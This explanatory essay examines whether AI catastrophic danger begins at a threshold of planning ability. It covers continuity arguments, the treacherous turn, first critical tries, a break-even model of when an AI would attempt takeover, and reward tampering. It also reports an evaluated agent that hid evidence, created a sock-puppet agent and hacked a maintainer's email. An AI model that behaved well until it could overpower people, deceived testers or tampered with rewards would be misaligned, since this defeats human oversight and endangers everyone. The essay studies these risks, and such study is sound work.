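# Is there a threshold in AI planning ability at which catastrophic danger begins?

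## Agentic planning, catastrophic danger and four meanings of "threshold"

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system plans a series of steps, carries them out with tools such as a web browser, and changes course when something goes wrong. Some systems lose track of the task after a few minutes' worth of work, while others finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns a system that could plan well enough to take power away from people and keep it. Researchers, companies and governments often talk about a "threshold", as if the world were safe below some level of planning ability and unsafe above it. People disagree about whether such a level exists, partly because the word "threshold" has at least four meanings.

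"Catastrophic danger" means a substantial chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting disempowerment of humanity. Both the chance and the harm are matters of degree. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted twelve hypothetical AI disasters by how badly they would hurt people and how hard they would be to stop. The playbook divides them into three levels, from least to most serious. People can contain deviations fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as bad as human extinction. The playbook describes these boundaries as rough and leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place.

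### What counts as agentic planning

The definition of agentic planning comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A system plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries those plans out. It therefore needs a model that links actions to outcomes, criteria for ranking the outcomes, and a way to choose actions whose predicted outcomes rank high. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.

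AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is an agentic planner in this sense. So is MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. A thermostat reliably brings about a certain temperature, but it is not an agentic planner because it does nothing close enough to planning with a model. Forest fires and balls rolling downhill are not agentic planners either, for the same reason.

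Other cases are less clear. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith thought it an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might do something like planning as it predicts text, but its output need not reveal whether it does. A language model does not count as an agentic planner just because it writes a good business plan on request, since it may not be choosing its words for their effects. Several modules that do not plan individually can also form a planner together. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive in which one module proposes plans, another forecasts earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another splits the plan into tasks.

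A system meets the definition if someone who treats it as having a model and objectives would predict its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings.

AlphaGo plans very well but poses no threat, because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith therefore also requires strategic awareness, which means that the system's models must represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. A strategically aware system could answer, about as well as a person, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the same knowledge in its plans.

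Agentic planning and strategic awareness both come in degrees. Carlsmith says this explicitly about strategic awareness, and places planning on a spectrum with several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Carlsmith judged that existing agents already met several of the conditions for dangerous agency, including planning, "at least in weak forms".

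There is a mathematical result that points the same way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents in a simple environment with finitely many states, where an action leads from one state to another with some probability P. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals, and always succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would. Then an observer can recover an estimate of each P from the agent's choices alone, by offering it pairs of incompatible goals and noting which it goes for. The error is at most

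√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with even odds and an agent that plans perfectly (δ = 0), this guarantees an error of no more than 0.1 once n reaches 51, and of no more than 0.01 once n reaches 5,001. Better planning over longer chains requires a more accurate model, and the required accuracy rises smoothly. The one sharp distinction is at the very bottom, where the same researchers proved that an observer can recover no model from agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. The environments are very tidy and the agent observes them in full, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to messier ones.

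### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If planning and awareness come in degrees, how much of them is dangerous? In a footnote to the 2021 report, Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for riskiness, and that he is sceptical that one exists.

A necessary condition is one without which the danger cannot arise. Some strategic awareness is a good candidate, at least for danger that comes from an AI seeking power on purpose, because a system that knows only the Go board cannot plan to gain power outside the game. But strategic awareness is not sufficient, since a system can understand power very well and still be too weak or too closely confined to get any.

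A sufficient condition for catastrophic danger requires a much higher level of ability. Carlsmith's preferred candidate for a precise line is full automation, the level at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Few would doubt that AI systems at that level *could* disempower people if they set out to, so full automation is roughly sufficient as far as ability goes, but Carlsmith does not think it is necessary. A system that outdid every human at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous enough even if it were bad at plumbing.

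In the wide band between the two, the answer depends on other things. Carlsmith deliberately sets his definition of advanced capability low in that band so that it includes systems that might turn out not to be very threatening. The band also moves, because which skills bring real-world power depends on the technology and institutions around them, and these change.

### Jump, bend, tipping point, drawn line

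A graph could show planning ability along the bottom and catastrophic danger up the side. People who say there is a threshold may mean any of four things.

A jump is a break in the curve, a point where even the smallest rise in ability brings a large rise in danger. For example, nobody can cross a ravine on a rope that is a centimetre too short to reach the other side.

A bend is a level at which danger starts to rise at a clearly different rate, without a sudden jump. Income tax works this way. Someone who earns one pound more than the limit of a tax band owes only a few pence more, but above that limit the bill grows faster as income rises.

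A tipping point is the level below which a process dies out and above which it can keep itself going. Epidemics are the textbook case. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, a single case leads to about 10 cases in all, and at 0.99 it leads to about 100, but the outbreak still ends. Above 1, it can grow until something else stops it. In the standard simple model, which treats infections as random and independent, the chance that one case sets off such an outbreak is zero up to an average of 1, then rises to 18% at 1.1 and 80% at 2. A graph of this danger bends upward at the tipping point. But if the disease arrives in 100 separate people, the chance that at least one of them sets off such an outbreak is already 86% at an average of 1.01, so the graph looks very nearly like a jump. The tipping point determines where the danger starts to rise, but how abruptly it rises depends on how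 many chances the process gets to start.

A drawn line is a level that people choose to trigger precautions, such as a speed limit or the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but a limit set there can still be useful because drivers and police need some number to go by. A drawn line is thus no evidence of a jump, a bend or a tipping point in the underlying curve. Choosing where to draw one is also hard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, it is difficult to assess at what level a model would be likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory precautions.

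### A steep rise without a jump

Smooth curves can look a lot like jumps. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, and a system gets each step right independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^100.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the 100-step plan | Length of plan that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | about 69 steps |
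| 0.999 | 90% | about 693 steps |

The plan's success rate rises gradually with p. Raising p from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the success rate by about 4 percentage points, and a tenth of that improvement raises it by about 0.4 points. If the success rate jumped at some value of p, even a tiny improvement past that value would raise it by a large amount. Someone who tested only the systems in the top and bottom rows might still conclude that the ability to finish the plan had appeared suddenly.

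The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*: a system with accuracy p on each step has probability s of completing a plan of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. They write that small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen the plans a system can manage beyond a certain "threshold", and point to sharp growth above 80%. But the formula has no special point at 80%, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the manageable length at every stage. For a 50% chance of success, the length rises from about 7 steps to 14 when errors fall from 10% to 5%, and from 14 to 27 when they fall to 2.5%. The take-off seen on a graph of accuracy disappears if the graph counts halvings of the error rate instead. Anyone who claims to have found a bend in a curve therefore needs to state the scale of ability used, since a different scale may straighten the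 bend, although no smooth change of scale can remove a jump.

Real plans break the assumptions. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, which makes p^100 too low. The estimate can also be too high. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task needed no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet among the models that answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because a model became more likely to make a mistake when it could see its own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before they answered did not show this effect.

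Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure builds up over longer, more realistic tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that test results from the research organisation METR fitted quite well with a model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days. Ord later dropped this model and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task.

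That conclusion may not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, each task can have a constant or even rising risk while the average over all of them still looks as if the risk were falling. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for five leading models in one METR release they are evidence against a falling risk, though under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The curve is continuous under all of these accounts of risk, so it has no jump whichever is correct. But its steepness depends on which is correct, and the difference is large at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time.

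The value of p also depends on more than the underlying model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of agents that splits a long task into the smallest possible pieces, so that each agent can concentrate on one step. Without error correction, a system would have to make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of finishing a million steps. People can raise a system's planning ability considerably by reorganizing its work, without training a better model.

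### Ability, propensity and permission

The chance of catastrophe depends on whether a model would attempt a dangerous plan, as well as whether it could complete one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity. A model has the ability to do something if it would usually succeed when it tried, but it may have no propensity to use that ability. For example, it may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and refrain from doing so. In the experiments of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar abilities but different propensities, such as different levels of risk aversion, performed differently on tasks in ways the researchers could predict.

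Permission is what people let a system do and what resources they let it use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as a separate condition. For people to lose control of an AI, the system needs sufficient abilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

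Arguments about AI danger have sometimes slid from one of these to another. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the step from "power would help an agent reach almost any goal" to "capable agents will seize power". Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that humanity ends up permanently disempowered.

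Some of Thorstad's evidence for doubting this is thin. For example, he cites a chatbot's assurance that it would not infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answers are a poor guide to what it does as an agent. His logical point still holds, and Carlsmith concedes much of it in the 2025 essay, where he accepts that an AI's incentive to seek power is not enough unless it outweighs everything else the AI cares about, including the risk of failing.

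Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects thresholds. Suppose a system would complete a catastrophic plan 37% of the time if it tried, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, and has a 1 in 10 chance of holding the access it needs. The danger is then 0.0037%. If its reliability per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999, as in the table, the plan would succeed 90% of the time. The danger more than doubles but is still only 0.009%, so crossing a threshold in ability may add very little danger. If the system's owner then gives it the access it needs, the danger rises tenfold with no change in ability.

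Multiplying the three quantities is a simplification, because they affect one another. A sufficiently able system might gain access that nobody meant to give it, for instance by manipulating people, and Stix and colleagues tell developers to plan for this. Propensity may also change with ability. Whether a bid for power makes sense given an AI's goals depends partly on how likely the bid is to succeed. This is the premise of the argument that danger begins at a break-even point, where trying becomes worth the risk.

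## The view that danger grows by degrees

Many researchers doubt that catastrophic danger begins at any particular level of planning ability. They expect each small improvement in planning to add a small amount of danger. The total could still become very large, and it could rise faster at some levels of ability than at others. But people would encounter systems that can do moderate damage before any that can do irreparable damage, which would give them a chance to learn from the smaller failures.

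### Weaker versions come first

The best-known argument for this view comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first. That version would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's example that AI will be able to make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before it can make it grow by 100% a year, probably some years earlier.

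The argument only works if a slightly worse version is possible and worth building. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why it usually is. Most technologies combine many small inventions and work passably without some of them. The arquebus of the 15th century was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. Powered flight and the fission bomb are exceptions. Few people were working on powered flight when the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession, and there is little middle ground between flying and not flying. A fission bomb does not work until all the parts are right, however many people work on it. Many people are working on AI, so anyone who expects a jump has to argue that AI, like the bomb, needs all its parts to be right before it works.

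In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano applied the argument to catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to become lethal suddenly, often describes a system that overpowers humanity with nanotechnology it designed. Christiano replied that before any AI could do this, less capable ones would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

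Weaker systems might hide what they can do and wait for a better opportunity. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and the training would weed out systems that held back. This is a good reply for abilities that developers try to bring out, such as programming, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody rewards a system for displaying, such as deceiving its supervisors.

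AI agents have already misbehaved on a smaller scale. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example that Christiano described in a lecture. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. An AI takeover would probably also involve deception, false allies and hacking, so researchers can study all three now at a survivable scale.

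Warnings may not come in proportion to the disaster, though. Yudkowsky has objected that no attack a tenth of the size occurred a year before those of 11 September 2001. An earlier attack partly undercuts his point, because al-Qaeda killed 224 people at two American embassies in 1998, about one-thirteenth of the 2001 death toll. But that warning did not prevent the larger attack. Christiano accepts much of the worry. He wrote in 2022 that there may be no "fire alarm" that gets everyone to agree about the danger in time, and that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. But he claims that researchers will have had a series of ever more capable systems to experiment on before then.

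### How often technologies jump

If jumps are rare in technology generally, that is some reason to expect smooth progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how rare they are in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The researchers collected suggestions of dramatic inventions, chose measures that each invention might have changed, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and gathered historical data on 38 trends. They extended each trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and checked how far ahead of the extended trend each new data point lay.

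AI Impacts measured the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a figure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted only discontinuities of at least ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count, because progress has only returned to the earlier trend (AI Impacts, 2019). Some trends were so patchy that a new data point could easily fall off them, so the researchers also used judgement to pick out "robust" cases, which clearly broke with a well-established trend.

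| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last column. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them, from an Egyptian pyramid to the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per kilogram from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram.

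Jumps can look rare or common in these figures, depending on how one counts. The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, but nearly a third of the trends had at least one, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so the true rates for similar technologies are probably lower. Even so, Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. Neither of the two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years' progress.

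Trends jumped most often when they measured something other than a technology's main purpose. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This supports the continuity view for general AI ability, since that is what developers are paying for. It is less reassuring about danger, a side effect that nobody is trying to raise steadily.

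Gradual progress can also cause a jump when it meets some requirement. The first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots made that flight in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

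Planning might do the same for AI. A system could get better at hacking and persuasion for years but gain little power from either because it loses track of long plans. Once it could carry out a long plan, all its earlier gains would start to add to its power. AI Impacts' evidence is therefore compatible with a jump in danger even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. People might still predict the jump. Grace notes that anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted the sudden leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons in 1957.

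AI might also be more prone to sudden jumps than other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several suggested reasons, including the gap between humans and apes. Another is that people can copy software almost for free, so there could be a huge number of human-level AIs soon after someone built the first. AI Impacts replies that most of the copies would replace copies of slightly worse software, as happens with a new audio player. The group found none of the suggestions convincing but regards the question as open.

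### Google DeepMind's working assumption

At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, relies on continuity in its safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plans for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps.

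The assumption is that capability grows smoothly with research effort, not necessarily with time. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might rise sharply within weeks, but research effort would have risen sharply too, so capability could still grow smoothly relative to effort.

The assumption of continuity lets developers work by trial and error, testing their safety methods on each generation of models and correcting mistakes before the next. They can also prepare for the abilities they expect over the next few increases in scale and leave anything far beyond that for later. For example, they can strengthen the sealed environments their models run in before any model can copy itself out. Without continuity, they would have to be ready for arbitrarily powerful systems at any moment, which Shah and colleagues consider economically impossible.

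Shah and colleagues' argument allows for some surprising jumps in ability, as long as they are infrequent and confined to narrow skills. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at one thing will probably still lack other skills that a real-life task requires. The argument also requires that no jump take a model from completely incapable to reliable in one step, because the harms that worry them most involve complex plans, which only a reliable model could carry out.

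Their evidence for smooth progress is strongest for broad collections of tests. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train the model. But when Owen predicted overall scores on two large collections across a tenfold increase in computing power, he was off by up to 20 points, an error that could hide a substantial unexpected change in performance.

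Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched reports of sudden gains and found that most were no bigger than 50 percentage points, with only a few in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 made this leap on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made it on a test that its designers had chosen to trip up language models. Both leaps followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, so models of intermediate size might have had intermediate scores.

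A gain of 50 percentage points could still matter a great deal. If a system's success rate on a dangerous task rises from 0% to 50% and it can make three independent attempts, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Its unreliability protects people only where a failed attempt would expose the system or prevent it from trying again.

All-or-nothing marking can also make steady improvement look sudden, as with the 100-step plan. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many apparent leaps became smooth when marked with partial credit. But Shah and colleagues concede that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, and that researchers may not know which smooth measure to use until after the leap.

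They also describe how abilities could leap without any new model. Someone outside the company might discover a much better way to use a model that the public already has. Users everywhere would then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for jumps, since some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They expect the effect to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump. But their main evidence for this is AI Impacts' research, so it has the same weakness of being more informative about progress in ability than about danger.

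### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI takes over these roles, the systems need people less, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

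A government that depends on taxes from workers has good reason to keep them healthy and educated. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason, much as some governments funded by oil can neglect their citizens. Each step toward such an economy might make sense to whoever takes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff may lose out to one that replaces them. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, the owners of AI companies can use their wealth to buy political influence, then use that influence to remove rules that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently disempower humanity even if AI never improves suddenly.

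On this view, danger depends on how much people hand over to AI as well as on how well it plans. The danger could keep rising for years after AI stopped improving, as slower firms and governments handed over more to it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is an overt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore includes a critical point, but it is in society, not in the AI. Developers could not find it by testing an AI system on its own, just as engineers could not predict the collapse of a rusting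 bridge by weighing the lorries that cross it.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list five dangers that accumulate over time: the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of present values, and people's growing dependence on machines to think for them. They point out that none of these requires any single AI system to misbehave.

These accounts rest on plausible mechanisms and scenarios rather than measurements. Slow harm also gives people time to respond, and societies have adapted to enormous economic changes before. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people respond through governments, markets and public debate, and would be losing control of all three. The weakest step is the claim that the harm would be permanent. People might still own the AI systems and be able to tax them or switch them off, so the accounts need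 a further argument to show that people could never use those powers to recover.

### When smooth change is too fast

Gradual change helps people only if they can act while it is happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes but would still be terrifying to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

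The time people have to react to growing danger depends on how fast AI ability improves. Suppose AI starts to pose some catastrophic danger at a certain level of ability and becomes overwhelmingly dangerous at four times that level. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so people have eight months to react if ability doubles every four months, but only four months if it doubles every two. If they need six months to put defences in place, they finish two months early in the first case and two months late in the second, even though the danger at each level of ability is the same in both.

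The public also sees progress in steps, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose a developer releases one every four months. If ability doubles every four months, each model is twice as able as the last, and two models fall within the dangerous range. If ability doubles every two months, each model is four times as able as the last, and only one falls within the range, possibly near the top. The public would then see a jump, even if progress looked smooth inside the company.

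*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the general point in symbols. Let C_AI be the capability of AI, let C_control be people's capability to control it, and let G be the gap between them, with everything measured on one fixed scale:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If C_AI rises faster than C_control over some period, the gap G grows throughout that period without a jump. This does not prove that people are losing control, since they may have started far ahead. The gap may also stop growing, because AI can strengthen people's defences too.

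Shah and colleagues put much of their hope in this last possibility. If progress accelerates, they expect to need AI's help with safety planning and monitoring, so that far more safety work could be done in a few months than is possible now. Christiano argued similarly in 2022 that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up safety research. This would help most with problems that researchers can solve at a computer. Legislatures and courts would not speed up nearly as much, and people would have to decide how far to trust safety research done by the systems it was meant to make safe.

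### High risk without a threshold

People who agree that there is no threshold can still disagree about the risk. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability is especially significant, and that artificial general intelligence will therefore have no immediate impact. On this view, comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads to bad policy.

Christiano, the best-known defender of continuity, is far more worried. He opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto in November 2026, by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow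 development, but thought the risk exceptionally high even if they did.

In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, AI much better than people at almost everything would exist within a year. These are one expert's judgements, and others would give very different numbers. But neither of his estimates requires a jump in ability. Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development, and thinks it quite likely that people would become unable to control the systems at some point along the way.

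The forecast fits awkwardly with his 2018 prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has lately grown by about 3%. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon doubled world output, there would have been no four-year doubling first. Weaker AI systems would still have come first, but people watching the economy would have had almost no warning.

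## The view that danger begins when an AI could overpower people

Gradual progress lets people learn from failures only if dangerous AIs fail visibly while they are still weak. Some researchers expect they will not. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to overpower people. People might then see years of good behaviour followed by a single successful takeover, even though the AI's abilities had improved smoothly.

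### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, a weak AI cooperates because it gains more from trading with people than from fighting them, and because they might switch it off if it seemed hostile. Both reasons disappear once it can resist them and take what it wants by force. Until then, a smarter AI is better at behaving well, so a developer could conclude from its own records that intelligence makes AI safer.

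Bostrom calls the strength required a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder complete control of the world. Carlsmith notes that the classic argument for AI takeover assumes slightly more, namely that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes.

The better an AI can hide its intentions, the less a clean test record shows about whether it is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI is waiting to turn on people. If such an AI never reveals its intentions, it will pass 100 tests as surely as a trustworthy one would, and the developer should still put the chance at 20% afterwards. But if it has a 1% chance of revealing them in each test, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of passing all 100. A clean record should then lower the developer's estimate to about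 8%.

### First critical tries

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concluded that people must succeed at alignment, or giving an AI the goals they want it to have, on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent AI, because a failure would kill everyone. His examples of such an AI include one that could hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could manipulate people like machinery and had some way to communicate with them. A system might have one of these abilities long before the other, so the examples suggest more than one dangerous level.

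Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the idea to the first moment when an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe partly because no AI could overpower them, but afterwards their survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. People may not know when that moment arrives, and their survival would also depend on the choices of any more powerful AIs that follow.

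Carlsmith points out that having only one chance to get something right is often nothing to worry about. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water, for example, is betting their life that it isn't poisoned. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. The dispute is therefore about whether practice on weaker AIs can teach people enough.

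Michael K. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that researchers could offer AIs fake chances to escape and still learn nothing about the first AI clever enough to recognise the test and pretend. Until then, the method might work for years, and hundreds of papers might report success. Even if no AI ever pretended, one with a decisive strategic advantage would have options that no earlier AI had, so nobody would have seen how such a system behaves when it has them.

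Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often moves from the claim that people get one critical try to the claim that they cannot learn anything from the tries before it. The readers who discussed Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) mostly agreed that these are different claims. One of the essay's examples is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts France built against Germany after the First World War. France had learned a good deal from that war, but not enough, and it got no second try in 1940. One reader replied that Germany also had only one try, and it succeeded. Another argued that the real disagreement is over how much of what people learn from weaker AIs still applies to stronger ones, and that the essay does not settle this.

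There may not be a single critical moment. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that an attempted takeover has some probability of succeeding, so there could be a succession of AIs, each slightly more likely to succeed than the last. The danger would then seem to rise gradually, though it could still jump for the reason given in the break-even argument.

### The break-even argument

Suppose an AI can either attempt a takeover or go on cooperating. Let W be how much it values a successful takeover, F how much it values a failed one, and C how much it values cooperation. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. The AI prefers the attempt when this is more than C, which means when

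p > (C − F) / (W − F).

With W = 100, F = 0 and C = 60, the break-even point is 0.6. If the AI has a 59% chance of success, the attempt is worth 59 and the AI cooperates. If it has a 61% chance, the attempt is worth 61 and the AI tries to take over. The danger therefore jumps from zero to 61% at the break-even point, even if the AI's ability increases only slightly.

Carlsmith explains what goes into these values in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). C is the AI's satisfaction with its best peaceful option. W combines its ambition, or how much it wants what a takeover would bring, with its inhibitions about what a takeover would require it to do. F reflects how much it dislikes failing. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies the same framework to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and would have an even chance of escaping with $10 million. Her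 decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how much stealing bothers her and how much she fears getting caught.

| Invented case | W | F | C | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Cooperation offers the AI little | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Cooperation is almost as good as takeover | 100 | 0 | 95 | 95% |
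| Failure costs the AI little | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Failure is very bad for the AI | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| The AI prefers cooperation to takeover | 50 | 0 | 60 | none |

The break-even point also determines how much warning people get. An AI that tries when its chance of success is 20% will probably fail, and people can learn from the attempt, whereas one that waits until its chance is 95% will almost certainly succeed. Anything that makes cooperation more attractive to the AI, or failure worse for it, therefore delays the attempt, perhaps for ever, but makes any attempt that does come more likely to succeed.

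None of this matters much in the classic argument, which assumes the AI is almost certain to succeed. Such an AI can ignore the cost of failing, so it will attempt a takeover as long as W is even slightly greater than C. Carlsmith thinks the argument relies very heavily on the assumption of near-certain success, and that the AI's choice becomes much harder to predict without it.

### Whether a takeover would serve the AI's objectives

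The argument works only if W is greater than C. Cohen has tried to show that this would hold for one important kind of AI, agents built by reinforcement learning, whose training favours whatever actions earn the most reward. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would find that it could seize the physical process that delivers its reward and set the reward as high as possible. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from interfering. Because the risk of interference would never reach zero, the agent would always have a use for more resources.

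Cohen assumes that the agent forms theories about the world at least as well as people do, seeks out information when the benefit outweighs the loss, does not rule out in advance that tampering could earn it reward, and can experiment with tampering without losing much. Cohen also assumes that some course of action would lead to a successful takeover, but does not claim that every AI fits this description. Today's language models, for example, get most of their ability from imitating human text, though developers then train them further with reinforcement learning.

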